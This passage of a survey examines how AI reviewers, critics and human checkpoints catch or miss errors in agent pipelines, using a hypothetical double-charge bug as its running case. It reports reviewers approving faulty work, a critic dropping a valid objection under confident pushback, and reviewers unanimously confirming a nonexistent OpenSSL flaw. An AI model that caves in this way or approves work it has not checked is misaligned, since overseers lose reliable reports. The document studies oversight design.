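| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% results from the design, because Farrag had discarded any conflict that a model could spot from the document alone. The 98.3% is more informative, since it shows that the reviewer nearly always noticed a conflict when it could read the requirement. Farrag did not filter omissions this way, and many left clues in the rest of the document.

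Repeating a review without the conversation was a poor substitute for showing the reviewer the conversation. Farrag looked at 140 omissions that two reviews without the conversation had both missed. A third such review found 11 of them, while reviews with the conversation found 121.

For defects visible in the document, the two conditions were equivalent within the 15-point margin Farrag had set in advance, and any difference was probably less than 5 points in either direction. Reading the conversation therefore didn't noticeably distract the reviewer. When Farrag lengthened the conversation to about 10,000 words for 15 of the documents, the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions.

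This doesn't show that an author's reasoning is harmless. The scripted conversations stated each relevant agreement once, clearly and correctly, and the assistant never argued for a mistake. Real conversations may also include decisions that are later reversed. The prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, but the reviewer hadn't written the design, so the experiment doesn't measure an author's attachment to its own work. Models judged which defects each review had found, and their judgments weren't checked against independent human labels.

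Farrag also tested the five-stage review in Google's plugin, in which separate agents check, among other things, whether the design is understandable, technically sound and ready to build. Without the conversation, it found 44.9% of the planted defects, compared with 50.4% for a single reviewer. Under another judging procedure the difference was too small to be clear, so the safe conclusion is that the five stages found no more defects than the single reviewer. They also took about 9 minutes instead of 1.8. The single reviewer's instructions listed the kinds of defect to look for, but the five-stage review also had no advantage over a reviewer with generic instructions.

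Access to the conversation made far more difference than extra stages, but developers don't always provide for it. Farrag checked the documentation of eight design tools, seven of which describe a review step. Four prescribe a fresh context for the reviewer, but only two explicitly list the original requirements among its inputs.

### A reviewer that can run the work

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the reviewer both the task and a way to test the result. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The researchers ran seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks.

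When the coding agent finished, a separate critic started in a new session with the original task. The critic, a cheaper model called Qwen3.7-Plus, could run its own checks in the agent's working environment but was told not to change the work. If it objected, the agent received the critic's findings and could revise the work once before the system accepted it.

In one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates on lines that also contain an internet address. It tested its pattern and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed the date. MiniMax-M2.5 repaired the pattern and passed. In a separate run without a critic, the same model also assumed that the date would come after the address, and it failed.

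Zhang and colleagues varied the critic in two ways. A task-first critic listed its checks from the task alone, while a claim-guided critic also read the agent's work for claims and assumptions and tried to disprove them. Some critics saw only the agent's changes, and others saw the whole run, including the agent's reasoning and commands. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, over the same agents without a critic.

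| Critic's starting point | What it saw | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Agent's claims | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task | Whole run | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Agent's claims | Whole run | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Counting the critic and the revisions, these designs cost 13% to 25% more than running without review on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% more on SWE-bench Verified.

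Starting from the task gave the larger gain in three of the four comparisons, but this is weak evidence that it works better. With so few tasks, gaps of one to three points could easily be chance. On Terminal-Bench, the claim-guided critic that saw only changes also had a different baseline, 56.8% instead of 55.1%. The agents it reviewed finished at 62.7%, compared with 62.0% for those reviewed by the matching task-first critic.

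Showing the critic the whole run didn't have a consistent effect either. It raised scores by about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised them by 1.0 point for claim-guided critics but lowered them by 2.7 for task-first ones. On 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters favoured the work more strongly when the critic had seen only the changes. Reading the whole run also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving a critic the task and the changes by default.

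None of the critics was told to trust the agent. Even the claim-guided prompt described every claim as a hypothesis to falsify by running the work. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when a reviewer accepts the author's account as background, as the shop's reviewer did with the plan.

Some of the critics' benefit may have come just from making the agent keep working. In another condition, the harness sent the agent a message that an automated check had found its work incomplete, though no check had been run. The best version of this false rejection raised accuracy by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the critics' results. But false rejections cost about 50% to 75% more than no review, so real findings were at least a cheaper way to get similar gains.

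More review improved accuracy somewhat on Terminal-Bench. Accuracy was 62.7% with one critic, 65.8% with four critics in separate sessions, and 66.1% with up to four rounds with one critic. Using four critics cost less than repeated rounds because the agent received all their findings together and revised its work once.

These critics all worked from the benchmark's own task description, whereas the reviewer in the shop got its task from the plan. A critic told to confirm that the program refreshes the order status could run the code, see the refresh and approve it. Running the code would help only if the critic also had the complaint.

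### When the author's reading replaces the request

A conversation can mislead a reviewer when it mixes the author's misunderstanding with the request. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) comes closest to testing this. In one of its benchmarks, a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece, and the assistant often misreads the early pieces and sticks to its misreading.

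The researchers added a reviewer that first wrote down the requirements using only the user's messages and the system's instructions. It then compared the assistant's work with those requirements and gave the assistant its notes before the assistant answered. In a variant, the reviewer could also read the assistant's messages while writing the requirements. The table gives the share of tasks the assistant then solved.

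| What the reviewer used to write the requirements | Maths | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| The user's and the assistant's messages | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No review | 60% | 16% | 4% |

When the reviewer read the assistant's messages, most or all of the benefit disappeared, and on maths and code the assistant did worse than with no review. Telling the reviewer to rely only on what the user had stated didn't close the gap. Each figure comes from a single trial on 19 to 25 tasks chosen because the model often failed them, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable, but it was large in all three kinds of task.

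Earlier reasoning could also hurt performance in experiments where models were solving problems rather than reviewing them. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) gave models 48 maths problems in pieces. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own earlier replies. *AhaPro* (2026) had two models resume picture puzzles after settling on a wrong answer. Removing their earlier reasoning, but keeping the picture, the task and a standard summary of the evidence, cut the share of attempts that kept the wrong answer by 31.7 percentage points for one model and 38.6 for the other.

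However, removing the reasoning helped the puzzle-solvers find the right answer only slightly more often, and they made more mistakes in cases they had previously got right. The earlier reasoning evidently carried some useful information too.

Removing the evidence along with the reasoning can make agents fail completely. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested this on a benchmark of customer-service calls about phone faults by deleting everything on the assistant's side of the conversation, including the results of its diagnostic checks. Success fell to zero, from 68–79% depending on the model, because the agents repeated checks until they ran out of steps. The two-step reviewer avoided this collapse but did no better than leaving the conversation unedited.

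### Requirements and evidence before conclusions

These results are compatible if a reviewer mainly needs to see the facts that an error contradicts. In Farrag's experiment, seeing the conversation helped with defects that contradicted it or left something out, and made no clear difference to the rest. Song's planted errors seem to have been mostly detectable from the work itself, which may be why the original prompt didn't help those reviewers. The critics in the harness study had a complete task description and could run the program to get new facts, so they didn't need to rely on the agent's account of the task or of how the program behaved.

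The clearest harm came when a reviewer had to work out the requirements from a conversation that also contained the author's misreading. A reviewer given a diagnosis instead of the complaint is in a similar or worse position, because it can't go back to the original words.

It therefore makes sense to separate the original requirements and raw evidence from the author's conclusions. Experiments support some parts of this advice better than others.

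| Material | In the shop | When the reviewer should see it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request or report | Customers' complaints | From the start | Tested on design documents and on tasks revealed in pieces |
| Raw evidence | Payment records and logs | From the start | Mostly inference: removing it crippled agents doing a task, but no experiment here varied it for a reviewer |
| The work and a way to run it | The changed code and a test environment | After writing down what a correct repair must do | Partly tested: critics who could run the work helped, but the study had no critic who couldn't |
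| Author's conclusions | The stale-cache diagnosis and the plan | Last, as claims to check | Inference: hiding the author's messages helped when the reviewer wrote requirements, but nobody has tested this with a wrong diagnosis |

With the complaints and payment records, the shop's reviewer could write down, before reading the plan, that the repair must make each order lead to one charge. The records would also point to the retry, which would give the reviewer a reason to doubt that refreshing the status would help, though it might still miss the connection.

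Showing the conclusions last is a compromise. The reviewer can learn from the diagnosis and the plan what the agents intended and where they made changes, so hiding them altogether would make some mistakes harder to find. If the reviewer has already written its own requirements, it can compare the plan with them instead of adopting the plan as its standard. Writing requirements first is similar to making a second diagnosis without seeing the first, but the reviewer only has to decide what a successful repair would do, not what caused the fault.

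Requirements and conclusions can be hard to separate. A rule that keeps the user's messages and drops the assistant's fails when a user replies "yes, do it that way" to a proposal that appears only in the assistant's message. The two-step reviewer's performance on such cases hasn't been measured. Farrag suggests that a short record of decisions might work as well as the full conversation, but whether that record would stay accurate as requirements change is also untested. A diagnosing agent's summary of the evidence may also leave out whatever doesn't fit the agent's theory. Giving the reviewer read access to the original records would avoid this problem.

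Having the requirements can also make a reviewer object too readily. As Farrag notes, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models judging code against requirements can reject correct implementations. In a pipeline, a mistaken objection could lead the coding agent to break a working repair. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with a prompt that requires critics to base their verdicts on what they observe when they run the work. For the shop, a test that shows two charges would be much more useful than an objection that the repair "may not handle timeouts".

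## Reviewing with a different model or with orders to refute

Even with the complaints and the payment records, the shop's reviewer might have accepted the stale-cache diagnosis. Developers can try to prevent this with cross-model review, in which one model checks a different model's work. They can also use adversarial review, in which the reviewer is told to refute the work rather than assess it. Both kinds of reviewer can object to correct work, so a fair test has to count false alarms as well as errors found.

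### What a checker from another family adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. The study used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of questions on maths, logic puzzles and general knowledge, but none on programming. The checking model saw the problem and the answer, reasoned about them, and called the answer correct or incorrect.

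To measure the benefit, they imagine a system that keeps asking for new answers until the checker accepts one. With enough attempts, the system's accuracy approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The benefit is therefore

verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the model that solves the problems.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right and 18 wrong, so its precision is 75%, a gain of 15 points over the model's 60% accuracy. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

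Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that a checker accepted more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more similar, even if the models came from different families.

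The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The comparison between families is weakened by the fact that the checkers didn't all review the same answers. A strong model checking itself encounters only a strong model's errors, which may be subtle. When it checks other families, it also encounters weak models' errors, which are more numerous and probably easier to spot. Part of the cross-family advantage may therefore come from which models wrote the answers.

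*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 olympiad-level proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best checkers, and both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's proofs than in the other two models' proofs. GPT-5 therefore caught its own errors more reliably than those of a model from another developer. Weak checkers marked nearly every step as correct, so replacing a strong reviewer with a weak one from another family could let more errors through.

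Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on maths and logic puzzles than on factual recall. Checking a recalled fact takes much the same knowledge as producing it, whereas a Sudoku is hard to solve but quick to check. A diagnosis could be easy or hard to check, depending on the evidence available. The shop's reviewer could check the stale-cache diagnosis with one query if it had the payment records, but otherwise it could only judge whether the diagnosis sounded right.

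### Difference or ability?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reuses the 30 works and 150 planted errors from Song's Cross-Context Review experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the works and reviewed them in new sessions. The new paper adds reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.006). But on the 29 works with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.184). The experiment can't show whether the mixed pair beat the two Claude reviews because its models differed or because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer.

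The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude's review found 56 and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 between them instead of 85.

These were among the best results from three runs of each reviewer. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%, so even the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Claude pair. But the Claude reviews come from the earlier experiment, so they include the doubtful records that Song reported there. Many were also in English, which may have lowered their scores against the Korean answer key.

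For single reviews, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3% and Claude had 28.6%, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%. On the ten programs, Claude scored 40.7%, higher than any outside model, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors in the programs than Claude did, but 35.6% of its findings matched a planted error, compared with 46.9% of Claude's. On the ten tutorials, all the outside models did better than Claude. With so few works of each kind, this is only a hint that a team might choose its reviewer by the type of work.

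Outside models can also raise false alarms because they don't know something the author knew. A keyword search put 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 unmatched findings in this group. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. A coding agent that believed such a claim might remove something that worked.

### What a rejection is worth

A reviewer's false alarms matter more when another agent acts on them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this with 100 olympiad maths problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Each reviewer saw the same solutions and accepted or rejected each one. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the criticism and revised its answer once.

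| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejections per repair | 6.6 | 2.3 | n/a |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors, but review by gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, led to more repairs. Self-review also wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. Flash-Lite kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong ones. An agent that accepted more of these rejections could have ended up below the 52% that Flash-Lite achieved without review.

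Final accuracy did not differ significantly between self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b (*p* = 0.238). False rejection rates clearly differed, although 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this may have lowered its detection rate, but it may also have hidden some false rejections.

Self-review scores higher than gpt-oss-20b on the verifier gain metric of Lu and colleagues. Of the 41 answers self-review accepted, 34 were right (83%), compared with 51 of the 72 that gpt-oss-20b accepted (71%). Self-review's acceptances were therefore stronger evidence than gpt-oss-20b's, though its rejections were weaker evidence. A system that discards rejected answers and tries again can tolerate some false rejections. But a bug-fixing pipeline usually revises rejected work, so it needs a reviewer whose objections are mostly right.

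It isn't clear whether gpt-oss-20b did well because it came from another family or because it was a good checker. In *Hard2Verify*, it judged proof steps better than Claude Sonnet 4, despite its small size. The weak Llama model also came from another family, and it changed none of the 100 answers.

### A second model's surprise as a warning

A second model can give a warning without writing a review. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure how unlikely it finds each token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the *T* tokens of the answer the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*T*</sub>, its surprise is

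(*p*<sub>1</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*T*</sub>)<sup>−1/*T*</sup>.

A two-token answer scores 10 if the second model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, and 1 if it is certain of both. The method can therefore flag an answer that the first model gave confidently.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73% of the time on average, where 50% would be chance. With the first model's own uncertainty as the score, the figure was 59%. It made no clear difference on MMLU whether the second model was more capable than the first. For some pairs of models answering trivia questions, however, the first model's own surprise at its answer was a better indicator of error. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two also worked better, though it took 10 to 100 times as much compute.

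Gorbett and Jana tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test them on diagnoses. A pipeline might use the score to choose which cases to investigate further, but a low score would be poor evidence that a diagnosis is right. A stale cache is a familiar cause of double charges, so a diagnosis that blames one would probably get a low score from any model, even if it were wrong.

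### What the same model can still find

A reviewer running on the same model can still find errors if it gets a narrower question and new evidence. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built *VeriHarness* to do this for long office and coding tasks. A model attempts a task ten times, and the same model then checks the results in separate sessions.

One session searches the source files for evidence to settle the points on which the attempts differ. Another looks for evidence against the points on which they all agree. A third reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and plans corrections. In a worked example, three attempts report a company's revenue. Two use a draft and the other uses the final report, and the version history settles which figure is right. All three give the figure in dollars, an error that comparing them would never reveal, but the source's metadata shows that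 it should be in euros.

Agreement was often misleading in practice too. On one benchmark, when ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right on 74% of the points, but the most common answer was right on only 47%.

Across five benchmarks, *VeriHarness* raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Opus. Majority voting over the same ten attempts gained less than one point with either model. An agent that could choose and revise an attempt using the same files and tools, but without the separate sessions and checking instructions, gained 3.5 points with each model, over half of the full improvement. Some of the rest came from human knowledge, because people wrote the checking instructions.

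On the one benchmark where Zhang and colleagues examined its verdicts, the session that challenged agreed claims never refuted a claim that all ten attempts had right. But it left many shared errors in place. In about 70% of those, it checked a correct intermediate result and missed a mistake in a later step. The shop's reviewer could fail in the same way by confirming that the cache is sometimes stale without checking whether that caused these charges.

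On tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing among them gained only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 where they differed. Choosing can't remove an error that every attempt contains, so the 0.6 isn't a fair measure of challenging agreed claims. When revision was allowed, Opus averaged 54.3 with only the disagreement session and 56.1 with both sessions, so challenging agreed claims added 1.8 points.

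The study shows that changing the question and the evidence can help even when the model stays the same. It had no outside reviewer, so it leaves open whether a different model would have done better.

### Assessing and refuting

A reviewer who is asked whether the stale-cache diagnosis is sound can approve it after finding that it fits the code. A reviewer told to refute the diagnosis has to look for a case in which it fails, and should approve it only if they find none. The order to refute changes what the reviewer looks for but doesn't give them any new facts.

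To be useful, an objection should be one that another agent can check. In the shop, it could be a counterexample (a sequence of events in which the repaired program still charges twice), a failing run of the simulated-timeout test, or a rival cause, such as the retry, with an observation that would distinguish it from the stale cache.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that diagnose faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Each agent must state a single falsifiable cause, with supporting evidence, counterevidence and predictions. The system treats agreement as corroboration. The agents work separately and use different methods of analysis, which may make their errors less correlated, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they still share a blind spot.

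Orders to refute may also lead a reviewer to invent objections. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 of 100 diagnoses are right. A reviewer that approves 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones objects to 4 right diagnoses and 14 wrong ones. If orders to refute lower these approval rates to 70% and 10%, the reviewer objects to 24 right diagnoses and 18 wrong ones. It catches four more errors, but most of its objections are now mistaken, so a higher detection rate alone isn't enough to recommend a prompt.

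Reviewers invent objections even without orders to refute. In the olympiad experiment, Flash-Lite correctly counted 17 circles in a geometry problem, then wrongly cited a result about triangles to argue that the number had to be smaller, and changed its answer to 7. Ordinary reviewers also approve faulty work. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), the tool OpenCode praised a file's description of a folder structure, although a human reviewer had pointed out that the description mentioned a folder that didn't exist.

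There is little controlled evidence on whether orders to refute help. In the closest comparison, from the harness experiment by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, critics told to disprove the agent's claims did no better overall than critics who started from the task. The two groups also had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order to refute.

The effect of a prompt on false alarms is also hard to predict. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers with no planted errors, and a panel judged which of their objections were clearly false. A more structured prompt, which did not order the reviewers to refute the papers, cut GPT-5.5's share of false objections on astrophysics from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised Claude's from 1.0% to 5.2%. On machine learning, it raised the share for every developer's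 models. GPT-5.5's share rose there even though it made fewer false objections, 9 instead of 12, because its total number of objections fell from 131 to 69.

### A critic for the reviewer

In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a critic challenged the reviewer's findings before the coding agent acted on them. The reviewer and critic exchanged comments until they agreed or reached five rounds. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

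The test of the method used 100 real code changes from GitHub. Another model compared the AI reviewers' comments with those from human reviewers, and the table gives the resulting F1 scores.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two reviewers working separately | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers and an agent that combines their reviews | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic, original instructions | 0.457 |
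| Reviewer and critic, with a rule about evidence | 0.533 |

With the original instructions, the critic made the reviews worse. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three speculative concerns, and the critic accepted them all and added another. In another, the reviewer approved a faulty change and the critic raised a valid objection. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic withdrew the objection, so the final review didn't mention the bug.

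Qiu and Gill then changed the rules so that a critic that disagreed had to either cite code that contradicted the finding or say that it had a concern but no such evidence. In response to a concern, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted its own finding, and drop the finding if the code refuted it.

The improvement in F1 from 0.457 to 0.533 is encouraging, but the new rules were based on failures in this benchmark, and both scores come from the same 100 changes. The gain may be smaller on new changes. F1 combines missed errors with false alarms, so the scores don't show which of the two fell. A valid comment that no human reviewer had made may have counted as a false alarm.

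The method did better on 105 programming problems, even before the new rules. Agents solved 77% of them with one reviewer and 87% with a reviewer and critic. But the agent revised its code only once with one reviewer, while it could revise repeatedly with the critic. In the harness experiment, just telling agents to keep working had produced gains close to those from real reviews, so extra revision may explain part of this result too.

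### Ten reviewers and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used adversarial review in a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Some agents argued that a suspected flaw was real, while others had orders to disprove it. In the first stage, the second group saw only the claim, not the reasoning behind it. The system discarded about 79% of some 171 suspected flaws.

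Early in the search, ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw would have let attackers decrypt messages by observing how the software handled malformed ones. Reviewers with orders to refute the finding endorsed it too. An agent in a new session then discovered the error by compiling the library and running a test. Agarwal responded by requiring an empirical check before reporting any flaw.

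Reviewers also made the opposite mistake when they unanimously rejected a suspected flaw in another library, lcms2, that later received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The 79% therefore measures how often the system rejected a claim, not how often it was right to do so. The number of other real flaws it discarded is unknown, and there was no comparison with reviewers told only to assess claims rather than refute them.

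The last stage used a model from another family, which rejected about five suspected flaws that had passed the earlier stages. In one project, it also found errors in 3 of 19 repairs that same-family reviewers had approved. This suggests a different model can catch mistakes that remain after several similar reviews, though Agarwal didn't test whether another review by the original model would have caught the same ones.

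### Debate about a shared premise

In a debate, agents exchange arguments before they or a judge decide. If the agents share a premise, they can disagree about everything else and still not question it. Two agents that had only the shop's plan might argue about where to refresh the status without asking whether a stale status had caused the double charges.

None of these studies gave debating agents the same wrong diagnosis and counted how often they questioned it. Related cases suggest that agents would sometimes question it if one of them had evidence against it and a reason to look for that evidence. The critic that gave in to a confident reply had found a real bug, but no rule required the reviewer to answer with evidence. That the critic gave in is also consistent with the conformity that researchers have measured in models under pressure from other agents.

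Adding a judge doesn't help if the judge is also missing the evidence. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, FoA, that investigated a failing online shop. The shop's cart service was reporting errors, and FoA's judge accepted the cart service as the root cause in the first round. The logs showed that the cart service could not connect to the inventory service, but FoA followed a fixed procedure that didn't include reading those logs. A single agent that wrote its own database queries followed the failed connection to the real cause, which had raised no errors.

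In the *VeriHarness* example, one session questioned the currency, a premise that every attempt shared. It did this without debate, but it had instructions to challenge agreed claims and access to a source that could contradict them. A debate could do the same in the double-charge case only if the agents argued about the diagnosis itself and at least one of them had the payment records.

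## Human checkpoints before implementation

The reviewers discussed so far have all been language models. A pipeline can also have a human checkpoint, where it stops until a person decides how to proceed. In the shop, a developer could look at the diagnosis before any agent plans a status refresh. Whether that helps depends on what the developer knows and what the pipeline shows them.

### What a person can add

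A developer who has worked on the shop for years may remember that the payment provider is often slow, or why someone added the retry. They can also call a customer or query the production database, which the agents may not be allowed to do.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge matters. In its experiments, models reviewed five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. When the bug required knowledge of the program's field to spot, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function interpolated rates by the wrong method, and in all five reviews the model raised a point about sorting instead and declared the code correct. Models from other families had similar gaps. The samples are tiny, and because no people took part, the experiments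 don't show whether a developer would have caught what the models missed.

People also tend to notice different things than models do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a scientific paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 3.4% for two humans. This suggests that a person's approval adds more to an AI review than another AI's approval does. But two reviewers who rarely make the same criticism could still miss the same error.

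A team that delegates most of its work to agents may also gradually lose the knowledge of the code that makes its checkpoint useful. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent.

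### When the person reads only the summary

Suppose the shop's developer receives a note saying that a stale cache caused the double charges, that the program now refreshes the status, and that all tests pass. The developer can confirm that these statements are consistent with each other, but without other information, the developer is in the same position as the reviewing agent.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. Several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar, but similarity is weak evidence of correctness if the agents share errors. The interviews show that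 these habits exist, but not how common they are or how many errors they let through.

### What a wrong suggestion does to experts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate of its size comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system but which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

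| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones, so the harm alone is probably smaller. Still, even very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

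*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates the two effects better because its nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI findings. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The count was 14 with AI and 18 without for moderately experienced readers, and 19 in both cases for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to establish that experience gives full protection.

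People can also read the evidence correctly and still follow bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors saw wrong AI estimates alongside breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. A developer might notice that the payment records look odd and approve the refresh anyway.

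The closest software experiment found a milder problem. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed code with planted faults, in some cases starting from a ChatGPT review that missed, on average, more than half of the faults. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI reviews redirected the developers' attention. With them, developers found more minor issues, but they found no additional serious ones and saved no time. The model is old, but a better one could still direct attention away from the faults it missed.

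### Whether the second reader should see the first decision

In many European breast-screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used records of 1,119,191 women in England to study what happens when the second reader can see the first reader's decision.

They estimated that when the first reader recalled a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Other readers would have arbitrated any disagreement, so a second reader who simply follows the first can prevent a further opinion.

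The benefit of hiding the decision is less clear. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader and 20.6% when it didn't, with no clear difference in how many cancers the readers found overall. The screening centres may also have differed in other ways, since first readers also recalled slightly fewer women when their decisions were hidden, which the hiding itself can hardly explain. An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found a larger effect in a programme without arbitration. Independent reading detected 83% of cancers, compared with 76% when the second reader saw the first reader's decision, but it also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

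Some evidence therefore supports independent human reading, but the measured effect is much smaller than the gap in the simulated AI experiment. The two results can't be compared directly, because the screening readers were following a colleague and most of the women were healthy.

### Diagnostic momentum

A diagnosis can seem more certain as it passes between clinicians, even if nobody adds evidence, which doctors call diagnostic momentum. One doctor writes "possible pneumonia", the next copies it as "pneumonia", and a third treats it as settled. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* says that clinicians pass on diagnostic labels at handovers, and that copied notes could make them more prone to anchoring. The paper leaves the size of this effect to future research.

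Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, tested a single handover by having medical interns diagnose six invented patients from referral letters, two with no suggested diagnosis, two with a correct one and two with a plausible wrong one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interns' average accuracy was 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, but these differences were not statistically significant. The interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses without a suggestion, but fewer with one, averaging 1.52 when it was correct and 1.42 when it was wrong.

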